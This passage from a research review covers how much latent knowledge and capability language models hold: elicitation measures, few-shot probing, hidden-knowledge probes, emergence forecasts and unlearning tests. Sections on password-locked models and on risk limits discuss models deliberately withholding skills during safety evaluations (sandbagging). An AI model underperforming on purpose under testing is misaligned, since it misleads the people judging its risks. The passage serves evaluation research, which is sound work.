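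The companion experiments on EDL suggest how to connect the two measures. LoRA fine-tuning freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones called an adapter. Adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per parameter in elicitation and at more than 1 bit per parameter in teaching. By these figures, an adapter would need between 80 and 800 parameters for Model F's 8 bits and fewer than 8,000 for Model G's 8,000 bits. The gap between the models is much smaller in adapter parameters than in bits, so a parameter count may separate elicitation from teaching less sharply than EDL does.

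Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used an even smaller update in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, trains a few numbers that control fixed random changes along the main directions of the model's weight matrices. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and gets a reward for correct answers. With 13 trained numbers, totaling 26 bytes, the model scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

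It is unclear how much of that was an improvement, because the paper gives the original model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. Its averages across six mathematics benchmarks are more informative. The model scored 40.3% without training, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

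Twenty-six bytes is 208 bits, which is far too little to hold the methods of school mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's earlier training included similar problems. If so, the update would still bring out existing knowledge, but some of that knowledge might be memorized problems rather than a general ability to solve them.

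Training a small number of parameters can still require many examples. The finished update fits in a short message, but the GSM8K run used 7,500 problems with known answers to find it. The run made three passes over the problems, with four attempts per problem in each pass, for a total of 90,000 rewards.

The size of the update needed also depends on the training method. With supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, training 13 parameters reached only 83% on GSM8K, and matching reinforcement learning took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. Morris and colleagues explain that supervised training teaches the model to reproduce every detail of a written solution, including many details of wording that don't affect whether it is correct. A reward for a correct answer carries at most one bit, and that bit is about the task. A researcher who judged only by the size of the update could therefore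 conclude that the same ability was taught in one experiment and elicited in the other.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested whether adapters could store random two-digit secrets, which the models can't have known already. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits, and reinforcement learning stored none. This supports the view that short runs of reinforcement learning mostly draw on what a model can already do, at least when the alternative is learning arbitrary facts.

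Other small updates recover much of what training adds to reasoning. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), an adapter with about 0.03% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning recovered 73% to 90% of its performance. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained adapters to imitate models already trained with reinforcement learning. Adapters trained on only 100 problems matched those models on two mathematics benchmarks. However, an adapter that imitates another model learns from that model's probabilities for every token, which contain far more information than 100 correct answers.

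### Reinforcement learning from one example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single geometry problem. This small model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics. Training on the one problem raised its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached with 1,209 problems that included this one.

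Another problem that worked about as well is to find the speed of the wind from its pressure on a sail. Without any training, the model usually got every step right up to the last one, the cube root of 2,048. In 128 attempts, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70, which is correct to one decimal place. The label, 12.8, was slightly wrong. It seems unlikely that this example taught the model much mathematics.

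Wang and colleagues also replaced the label and removed parts of the training objective. One part, the entropy term, encourages varied output and doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct.

| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0 |
| Full method, label 12.8 | 74.8 |
| Full method, label 12.7 | 73.4 |
| Full method, label 4 | 57.0 |
| Full method, label 929725 | 64.4 |
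| Entropy term alone, no reward | 63.4 |

More than 27 points of the improvement appeared without any information about the correct answer. Using the official label added only about 10 points over using a label that the model could never guess. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gain, both from some examples and from the full training set, to fixing the format, since the original model sometimes failed to give a final answer. With the sail problem, they also found improvement beyond format. These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the point in training where the model did best on the benchmark itself.

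The experiment is strong evidence that the model had far more ability than its first score suggested. It is weaker evidence that one label can unlock a capability, because much of the gain didn't depend on the label. The effect was also much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which went from 40.8% to 45.8% with the sail problem and to 43.2% with the full set.

"One example" also understates the amount of training. Each step used 1,024 attempts at the same problem, and the best result with the sail problem came after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts. To rank the problems, the researchers first trained on all 1,209 of them, although the ranking did not matter much, since nearly every problem they tried raised the score by about 30 points or more. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) designed a single problem that combined several subjects, and training on it improved reasoning more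 than training on a single natural problem did.

EDL doesn't yet cover these experiments, because its definition requires a correct label for each example, and reinforcement learning supplies only rewards for the model's own attempts. Donoway and colleagues leave that extension to later work.

Researchers still disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen3 model whose accuracy on 120 competition problems reinforcement learning had raised from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the original model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

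These solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so the 4% that came from the trained model was about 250 tokens per solution. A tutor who corrected 250 words of a student's solution could contribute a lot of mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also made the original model begin every solution with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, and this alone recovered 35% of the gain. This is clearer evidence of elicitation, because a fixed word carries no information about how to solve a particular problem.

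### The shortest program that does the task

Examples, parameters and prompts all supply information to a model, and Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them on one scale. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score:

C(task at score δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ

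C(task at score δ | model) = the same, when the program can use the model

The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task. A program's length includes any prompt, compressed training examples or adapter weights in it, but not the model itself or the standard Python libraries.

On GSM8K, the three pre-trained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. On English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to a reference translation. The best short programs used prompts, the best medium-length ones used training examples, and the best long ones used adapters.

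The researchers also tried to adapt a randomly initialised copy of Olmo3-7B, but it scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pre-trained model. Further training after pre-training made the programs much shorter. The smallest pre-trained model, SmolLM3, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score. After further training, lengthening the program beyond about 1 kilobyte barely improved the model's score. That training had included GSM8K's own training problems, which could partly explain the difference.

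Program length has an advantage over EDL because it isn't tied to one training procedure. A researcher can try many methods and keep the shortest program. But no algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so every measured length is only an upper bound on the shortest one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also can't estimate the shortest length without a model, so they can't compute how much information a model contains. They decline to name a length below which an adaptation counts as superficial. Like a parameter count, program length doesn't include the data or computation used to find the program, so the 545-byte program may have taken thousands of labelled problems to discover.

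### Fast learners

Suppose Model F learned the task from five examples because it is good at learning, rather than because it already knew the answers. Pre-training gives a model language, common patterns and a preference for simple explanations, all of which help with new tasks. A capable model might work out a newly invented operation, such as "multiply the two numbers and add three", from five examples, so its EDL would be small even though it had never seen the operation before. A small EDL would then be a sign of general ability, and a more capable model would appear to have more latent knowledge of everything.

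For facts, the reply given for Model A's 20 labels works here too. The answers to five four-option questions supply at most 10 bits on average, however good the learner is, so they can't be the source of thousands of correct answers about unrelated facts.

The reply is weaker for skills with a short description. Ten bits can't specify multiplication from scratch, but they may be enough for a model that can already add and repeat operations, and tends to combine the two. By Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition, such a model contains information about multiplication because it makes the shortest program for the task shorter. Their measure deliberately counts anything that helps, so it can't separate a stored skill from the parts needed to assemble one. For short rules, there may be no sharp boundary between the two.

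A comparison with a randomly initialised model doesn't answer the objection, because such a model lacks language and general learning ability as well as the skill in question. The experiment in which a model was first trained on multiplication answers it better. That training presumably left the model's general ability to learn much the same, yet it reduced the amount of information the model needed by a factor of 10 to 100. So specific knowledge makes a large difference that general ability doesn't explain.

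A researcher who can't control a model's earlier training could adapt control tasks. For Model F, they would invent a task with the same format and a similarly complex rule that can't have appeared in its training data, then measure EDL on both tasks with the same procedure. If the invented rule takes 500 examples and the real one takes five, general learning ability can't explain most of the difference. If both take five, the low EDL isn't evidence that the model already had the real skill. But the researcher has to judge whether the two rules are similarly complex, and a rule that looks new to them may be a simple variation on something the model has seen many times.

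## What do a few examples reveal that asking the model directly does not?

A model can fail a direct question even when it has the answer, because it misreads what kind of answer the user wants or because its training led it to withhold the answer. Worked examples can fix the first problem and sometimes the second. The difference between a model's scores with and without examples therefore estimates what the direct question missed, but only roughly, because the examples may also teach the model something.

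### Ten examples of each kind of fact

He, Cho and Glass (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Few-shot Knowledge Probing for Pretrained Language Models*, tested RoBERTa on 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. Given a hand-written sentence to complete, the model supplied the right word 25.8% of the time. Many of its errors were the wrong type of thing, which suggests that the sentence did not convey what kind of answer was needed. The researchers then tried several ways of using 10, 20 or 40 examples of each kind of fact, including the examples used to choose settings.

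| Use of the examples | 10 examples (%) | 20 examples (%) | 40 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best of several ready-made sentences | 34.9 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| Put the examples in the prompt | 49.0 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tune the whole model | 49.1 | 51.3 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tune a small set of weights | 49.2 | 52.4 | 54.5 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 57.5% with around 200 examples, so the first ten examples accounted for almost three quarters of the total gain. The wording of the question mattered little. Accuracy with ten examples was still 47.3% when the prompt contained only pairs joined by an arrow, with no words to explain the connection.

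The gain was even larger for questions that combine two facts, such as naming a product made by the company that a person works for. Accuracy rose from 14.4% without examples to 47.5% with ten in the prompt. He and colleagues partly attribute the low starting score to the complicated sentences that such questions need.

Some of the improvement comes from learning which words are plausible answers. Restricting RoBERTa to a smaller vocabulary raised its zero-example score from 25.8% to 31.9%. To test whether this could explain the whole gain, He and colleagues trained only the numbers that make each word more or less likely regardless of the question. This did far worse than the methods in the last row of the table, so the examples must have done more than teach the model which words are plausible.

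### Examples can supply the answers

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that examples about some people can often reveal facts about others. Researchers often assume they can't, since learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help anyone work out where John Donne was born.

On the same 41 kinds of fact, BERT got 31.1% right when prompted with hand-written sentences. Replacing the wording with vectors trained on 800 examples of each kind of fact, with 200 more for choosing settings, raised accuracy to 48.6%. One possible explanation is that BERT had stored far more of these facts than the hand-written sentences revealed.

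But a simple classifier trained on the same examples, without access to BERT, got 24.6% right. It could learn that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. For some kinds of fact, guessing the most common answer every time worked well. In the category about continents, 72% of the answers were Antarctica. The trained prompt seems to have learned this pattern too, since it placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

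Zhong and colleagues then classed a fact as "easy" if it could be predicted by the simple classifier, or by a copy of BERT that they had fine-tuned on the examples after erasing some or all of what it learned in pre-training. They classed all other facts as "hard".

| Prompt | All facts (%) | Easy facts (%) | Hard facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written sentence | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Automatically chosen words | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
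| Trained vectors | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

The trained vectors gained 34 points on the easy facts but only 9 on the hard ones. Nine points is a safer estimate of how much the hand-written sentences missed. It could be too high, because a better classifier might have found patterns in some of the hard facts, or too low, because BERT may really know some of the easy ones.

Zhong and colleagues' results show that training a prompt can add knowledge, as fine-tuning does, so the resulting score may overstate or understate what the model already knew. Researchers had treated that score as a better lower bound than the score without any training. *COPEN* (2022), a benchmark for knowledge of concepts, uses the score without training as a lower bound and the score after fine-tuning as an upper bound, because fine-tuning adds knowledge from the training data.

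Ten examples can reveal far fewer common answers than a thousand. They may show that Antarctica is a common answer, but they can't include the names of many manufacturers. He and colleagues also checked word frequencies and found evidence against common answers as the main explanation for their result. Their gain from ten examples is therefore better evidence of existing knowledge than an equal gain from a thousand would be.

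### A list in place of a question

In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) test what a model knows without asking it a question. To find out whether it knows when Einstein was born, they give it a list of other physicists, each followed by a birth year, and end the list with Einstein's name. The model has to infer from the list that his birth year should come next. They used 50 examples and compared the results with those from ready-made prompts, some written by people and some collected automatically from text.

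The comparison covered four models and 12 kinds of fact. The researchers scored the text each model generated. They also had each model choose from 100 possible answers, based on the probabilities it gave them.

| Method | Right answer in the model's text (%) | Right answer chosen from 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by people | 45 | 71 |
| Prompts collected automatically | 32 | 50 |
| List of 50 examples | 61 | 78 |

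When the models answered in their own words, the list scored 16 points higher than the prompts written by people. When they chose from fixed options, it scored only 7 points higher. More than half of the list's advantage therefore came from showing the model what an answer should look like, which matters to a user but is weak evidence of what the model knows.

Even the 7-point gap may be an overestimate. The ready-made prompts were selected at random, so a carefully chosen question might have done better. Fifty examples can also reveal which answers are common, as in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. But better wording probably wouldn't close the whole gap, since *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) found that models hold more facts than even the best single prompt reveals.

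Wu and colleagues also measured how many examples each model needed, using the birth years of Nobel laureates. The models that were most accurate with 50 examples generally needed fewer to reach 95% of that accuracy. This fits the idea that extraction takes fewer examples when a model knows more. However, the examples here mainly show the model what is being asked, so the count also depends on how quickly the model recognises the pattern.

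Two further experiments support this interpretation. The researchers replaced 40 of the people in a list of 200 laureates with invented ones, which hardly affected the probability of the right answer for the others. When they instead gave 40 real laureates the wrong birth years, that probability fell sharply. The list with invented people was still clearly about birth years, whereas the wrong years suggested that the answers didn't have to be true. An evaluator whose examples contain mistakes could therefore badly underestimate what a model knows.

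Models further trained as chat assistants almost always scored lower than the versions without that training, and *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* reports a similar effect. The training may have removed some facts. It may also have made a bare list of names and numbers unusual text for the model to continue, in which case the model could still contain the facts.

The two ways of asking also test slightly different knowledge. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a list pairs France with Paris and Spain with Madrid. A model that correctly continues the list for Germany has shown that it knows how Berlin is related to Germany, but not that it knows the word "capital" for this relation, which a direct question also tests.

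### Answers a model can recognise but doesn't give

Examples can also train a probe, which may recognise a right answer that the model doesn't produce. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared the two on the same scale. For each question, they collected right and wrong answers and gave each one a score. They then defined the model's knowledge as

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

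The score can come from the model's output or from a probe on its activations. If the probe's score gives a higher K than any output-based score does, the model has what the paper calls hidden knowledge.

One of the study's questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. There were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Scoring each answer by how likely Gemma 2 9B was to write it ranked three of the pairs correctly, and "BMW" scored highest. Asking Gemma whether each answer was correct, and scoring it by the probability of "correct", ranked five pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

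The full study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the true one if it was missing. The probe had the highest average K for every model and every kind of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best score from the output (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5). The advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

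The best score from the output always came from asking the model to check an answer. Checking requires no training or labels, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. A tester who reads only the model's first answer will therefore miss some knowledge that a different question would reveal.

In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe was probably not just favouring answers the model found probable. It could have learned to do so, because the right answer in its training data was always the model's first choice, but it would then have ranked an answer the model had never produced near the bottom.

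This knowledge is hard to use. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, and using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. It would have been 32.0% if the true answer had always been among the candidates, but adding the true answer requires already knowing it.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained their probe on far more than a few examples. They used 2,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and found that 1,000 worked almost as well, but they don't report results for smaller numbers. Armstrong and colleagues used only 50 labelled questions, and their probes usually did worse than the models' own output. The number of labels may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, although they also used different questions and methods.

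*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) draws a similar distinction without looking inside the model, so its method also works on models whose weights are private. A fact counts as encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one suitable context, such as when continuing the original text from just before the fact appears. It counts as known only if the model gets it right however the question is phrased, including when the question is reversed. A single direct question can't settle either, because the model may fail it despite having encoded the fact, or answer correctly and then fail another phrasing.

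### Restoring a skill that a model withholds

Nobody knows exactly how many facts Gemma or RoBERTa contains, so these studies can't measure how much they missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model with a known hidden skill and trying to bring it out.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used models that perform a task well only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise perform like a much weaker model. The researchers tried to restore the full skill without the password, and compared the result with the models' performance when given the password.

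On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the skill. Going from 4 demonstrations to 512 made little further difference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, restoring most of the skill took a few hundred demonstrations.

The difference between one demonstration and 300 is much smaller when measured in bits. The answer to a four-option question carries at most 2 bits, so 300 answers carry at most 600. A single 300-token program carries 300 bits if its tokens average 1 bit each under the model's predictions. One demonstration can therefore contain a fairly similar amount of information to 300, and comparing the counts across tasks would be misleading. Training also repeated the demonstrations many times, so one demonstration doesn't mean one training step.

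The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often well below their real ability, and more demonstrations didn't help. On a task of explaining the mistake in a program, the locked model fell far short of its real ability even with good reference answers. It came close with demonstrations from the strong model it had learned to imitate, which suggests that the reference answers were hard for it to copy.

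Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a safety test in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude to check for dangerous biological and cyber skills. If Claude 3 could do better than the earlier model, the test might have missed the difference.

Demonstrations usually restored skills in areas well beyond those they covered. Examples from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, and examples of either programming or mathematics improved both when both were locked. This mostly held even when each area had its own password, though results varied on MMLU. Demonstrations from an area outside the data used to lock the model were less effective.

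If nobody can demonstrate the skill but someone can recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning is an alternative. In one version, researchers repeatedly have the model attempt many problems and train it on its best attempts. This restored most of the model's skill at programming and explaining mistakes, but it took up to 32,000 graded attempts. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a good answer to learn from. When the locked model's output was random, reinforcement learning failed completely.

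Most of these models acquired the skill first and learned to withhold it afterwards, which may have made it unusually easy to restore. To check this, the researchers trained very small networks that withheld a skill from the start. Restoring it took two to four times as much data, but the total was still small. Naturally hidden skills could be harder to restore, because the locked models had been trained intensively on the hidden skill and a simple password controlled whether they used it.

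In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that need fewer resources. They tested password-locked models and a second kind of model they had designed to resist elicitation better. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both, but activation steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the more resistant model. The researchers found signs that combining methods helps, but they recommend fine-tuning where possible.

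A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and it is weaker evidence when the task is to write a program than when it is to choose an option. A multiple-choice test supplies the possible answers, so the model can withhold only its choice among them.

### Can the number of examples forecast an ability?

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, with accuracy staying at chance up to a certain size and then starting to rise. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning moves this point towards weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves it further. A small model that can't do a task from a prompt may be able to do it after fine-tuning on a few thousand examples.

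They measured the strength of a model by its pre-training loss L, the average log loss on ordinary text, which is lower for stronger models. They described the accuracy on a task as

accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where B is the score of a model without the ability, A is how fast accuracy rises once the ability appears, and E is the loss at which this happens. For D fine-tuning examples,

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

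where k, α and C are constants that the researchers fit to the results.

Suppose α is 1 and each eightfold increase in data raises E by 0.1. If the ability appears at a loss of 2.2 with 4,096 examples, it appears at 2.1 with 512 and at 2.0 with 64. Extrapolating to 8 examples, about as many as fit in an ordinary prompt, gives 1.9. We would therefore expect a model with a loss of 1.9 to start doing the task from a prompt, without fine-tuning.

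Snell and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks. They fitted the formula to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, which had little or none of the ability, and compared the forecasts with the results of larger models from the same series. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss. The earliest successful forecasts for MMLU and the GSM8K word problems used models trained with about a quarter of the computing power at which the ability appeared. The other two benchmarks required about half.

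They also applied the method to a set of hard programming problems on which even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored only 0.16%. They forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger Llama 2 model to test this on.

The number of examples one model needs is not enough to predict how far the loss must fall before a model can do the task from a prompt. In the invented case above, a model with a loss of 2.1 needs 512 examples and is 0.2 away from that point. If an eightfold increase in data raised E by only 0.02 on another task, a model that needed 512 examples there would be 0.04 away. Telling these cases apart takes several models and several amounts of data. The smallest amounts matter most because they are closest to an ordinary prompt, and in Snell and colleagues' experiments they were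 often a few hundred examples.

Always giving the most common answer in the training data scores 2.6% on GSM8K, so a small rise after fine-tuning may only mean that the model has learned which answers are common. Snell and colleagues allow for this by letting the starting score, B, be higher after fine-tuning.

A forecast applies only to models built in a similar way. Two series of models that differed only in their pre-training text became able to do MMLU at different points, though the method correctly predicted which series would do so first. Tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents, may also respond less to fine-tuning.

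Within these limits, the method can work without settling whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or helps to create one. Snell and colleagues leave that question open, and excess description length is meant to answer it. A developer who wants only a warning about the next model may not need the answer.

### When a low score sets a limit on risk

Eliciting an ability shows that a model can do at least that well. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know a level that the model won't exceed. A low score after elicitation establishes such a limit only under further assumptions, which depend on where the danger comes from.

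If the danger comes from people who misuse the model, the testers must be at least as good as those people at bringing out its abilities. Judging this means comparing the two groups' skills, data, computing power and access, and the comparison can go out of date as methods improve. A company that keeps the weights private can then repeat the test and change its safeguards, but it can't take back weights it has published.

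If the danger is that the model itself behaves differently in use than in tests, one requirement is that any tendency to hold back shows up in the training examples as well as the test. Suppose a tester randomly splits 20 dangerous tasks, half for fine-tuning and half for testing, and the model holds back on only one. There is an even chance that this task is in the test half, so the model is never fine-tuned on it directly. The wide spread of restored skills in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments is encouraging, but those models withheld whole areas, not single tasks.

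The training also has to penalise the model for holding back. Training on human demonstrations doesn't do this if the model could outperform the demonstrators, as the experiment with Llama 7B suggests. Grading the model's own answers also fails if the graders can't tell an adequate answer from an excellent one. This problem will grow as models become more capable than the people who test them.

Finally, the training has to produce the better behaviour from the examples available. This is plausible when something as simple as a password controls the skill, but less so for an ability that nobody can train directly, such as learning a job over several weeks.

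A tester can check part of this by making a copy of the model that withholds a known skill, applying the planned elicitation method, and counting how many examples it takes to restore the skill. If it takes 50 demonstrations, 200 would be a more reasonable minimum for the real model than 50, because Greenblatt and colleagues' small networks needed up to four times as many when the withholding was there from the start. But this check covers only the kinds of withholding the tester has thought of and the skills the tester already knows how to bring out.

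### The case for simply asking

Direct questions and ordinary prompts have the advantage of needing little compute, so they can be used on thousands of tasks. By contrast, Gekhman and colleagues had to generate and grade 1,000 answers to every question, and the compute this took kept them from testing larger models. Prompts also don't require access to a model's weights or activations, so outside researchers can use them on commercial services. A test without examples needs labels only for scoring, whereas good demonstrations of a dangerous skill may take an expert days to write.

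Asking the model directly also shows what most users will get. Someone who asks Gemma about the Volvo B58 will probably read that BMW makes it, whatever a probe could find in the activations. The model's answers matter more than its hidden knowledge for estimating how often it misinforms users.

Success without examples is also easier to interpret, because the model had no examples to learn the task from and must already have had the ability. If a model explains a dangerous procedure when simply asked, the tester can skip the demonstrations. Methods that take more work are worthwhile mainly when the model does badly, because the tester then can't tell from the direct question whether the model lacks the ability or just hasn't shown it.

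According to Greenblatt and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all announced plans by 2024 to use fine-tuning when testing for dangerous abilities. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models should use state-of-the-art elicitation and reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. The possible methods include fine-tuning and prompt engineering, but the code doesn't set a number of examples. Elicitation should at least match what realistic misusers could manage. For a model with public weights, that would include fine-tuning on as many examples as they could collect, while for a chat service it might include only prompts.

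## Does fast relearning show that a model never forgot?

Unlearning methods alter a trained model to remove dangerous or private knowledge. To check whether they work, researchers often retrain the model on the removed material and count the examples, tokens or training steps it needs to recover the knowledge. A low count suggests that the knowledge was only hidden. But a capable model can also learn new material quickly, so a low count is evidence that the knowledge remained only if a model that never had it would need much more training.

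A model can quickly appear to recover knowledge it never had. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) describes small image networks trained on handwritten digits with one digit left out, which at first they never recognised. After researchers refitted only the last layer on all ten digits, the networks recognised the missing digit 95.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% for a network trained on all ten from the start. The networks had no memory of the digit to recover, but the features they had learned from the other nine also worked for the tenth.

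### The effort that memory saves

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used relearning to measure memory in a book published in 1885. He learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and timed how long it took to learn them again. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, write his measure as

savings = (L − L_t) / L

where L is the time the first learning took and L_t is the time relearning took after a delay t. Savings are 1 if nothing has been forgotten and 0 if relearning takes as long as the first time. After a day, Ebbinghaus's savings were about 0.34, so relearning took two thirds of the original time. A person who can't recite a list may still relearn it faster than a new one, and savings can reveal this where a recall test can't. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, obtained similar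 results from one person who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists.

Psychologists rarely use the method today, partly because people get better at learning lists in general, which shortens relearning whether or not they remember the original list. Savings scores are also hard to compare unless each minute of study adds the same amount of memory. Murre and Chessa show that Ebbinghaus's data fit this assumption well. Language models' learning curves often don't, because they tend to fall steeply and then flatten. Savings of 0.8 therefore don't mean twice as much memory as savings of 0.4.

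The formula also needs L, the amount of training it took to learn the material the first time. Ebbinghaus could time this, but a language model picks up a fact somewhere in billions or trillions of tokens of text. The closest substitute is the amount of training a similar model needs if it has never seen the material.

### Old associations that return together

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, found that a neural network can recover knowledge that it isn't retrained on. They trained a small network to link 100 random lists of ten bits to 100 other random lists. Then they taught it five new associations, which damaged the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the old associations, the other 50 at first improved almost as fast. This happened even when they retrained it on only ten.

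Because the associations were random, the ten contained no information about the other ninety. Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that a network spreads each association over many weights, which all the associations share. Learning the five new associations moves the weights away from their old values, and retraining on any of the old ones tends to move them back.

They worked out the size of the effect for a simple network with no hidden layer, whose weights have been disturbed at random. If c is the expected benefit to one association from retraining on another, relative to retraining on it directly, then retraining on n associations improves the others at

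n·c / (1 + (n − 1)·c)

times the rate of the retrained ones. For random inputs of zeros and ones, c is 0.25, which gives 94% for 50 associations and 77% for ten. This holds only at the start, and the benefit to the other associations shrinks as retraining continues.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar mechanism in unlearning. The researchers erased one clause from a network, then fine-tuned the network on unrelated clauses, and the erased clause came back. Nearly all of the weight change during fine-tuning reversed the change from the erasure.

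### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, objected that relearning time has no reliable baseline, so you can't tell from the number of steps whether the knowledge was hidden or gone. They instead retrain the unlearned model on some of the facts it should have forgotten and test it on the rest. The facts must be independent, so that knowing the year of one event doesn't help with the year of another. The retraining then can't teach the tested facts, and if the model gets them right, the information must already have been in its weights.

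Under one definition, unlearning removes a fact if the model's weights then have zero mutual information with it. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different.

Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3 8B on the years of historical events, on the general-knowledge test MMLU and on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge from which they had removed overlapping questions. For each dataset, they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. They compared three unlearning methods. One raises the loss on the unwanted facts while keeping it low on other text, and another trains the model on wrong answers. The third, RMU, disrupts the model's activations on unwanted material while preserving them elsewhere. The measure was

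recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. Guessing inflates this figure slightly, because the questions have four options. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%, and the unlearned model would have recovered 83% of the original's advantage over guessing.

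A fourth dataset contained birth years of fictional people, which the researchers first taught to the model by fine-tuning. After retraining on some of these birth years, a model that had never learned any of them scored at most 31.2% on the rest, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This baseline, which relearning time lacks, confirms that the retraining taught the model almost nothing about the tested facts.

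On these invented facts, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, a model with no knowledge of the facts would have about the same rate. Facts from fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from pre-training, and an evaluation that uses only invented facts could make an unlearning method look better than it is.

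A high score on this test is strong evidence that the model still had the facts. A low score is weaker evidence that they are gone, because a model might store each fact in a different part of its weights, so that retraining on some wouldn't bring back the others. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent parts.

### Newer unlearning methods

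Some later methods do much better on tests of this kind. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed facts on five topics, retrained the model on two of them and tested it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. But in another of the paper's tests, retraining raised an unlearned model's score to 58%.

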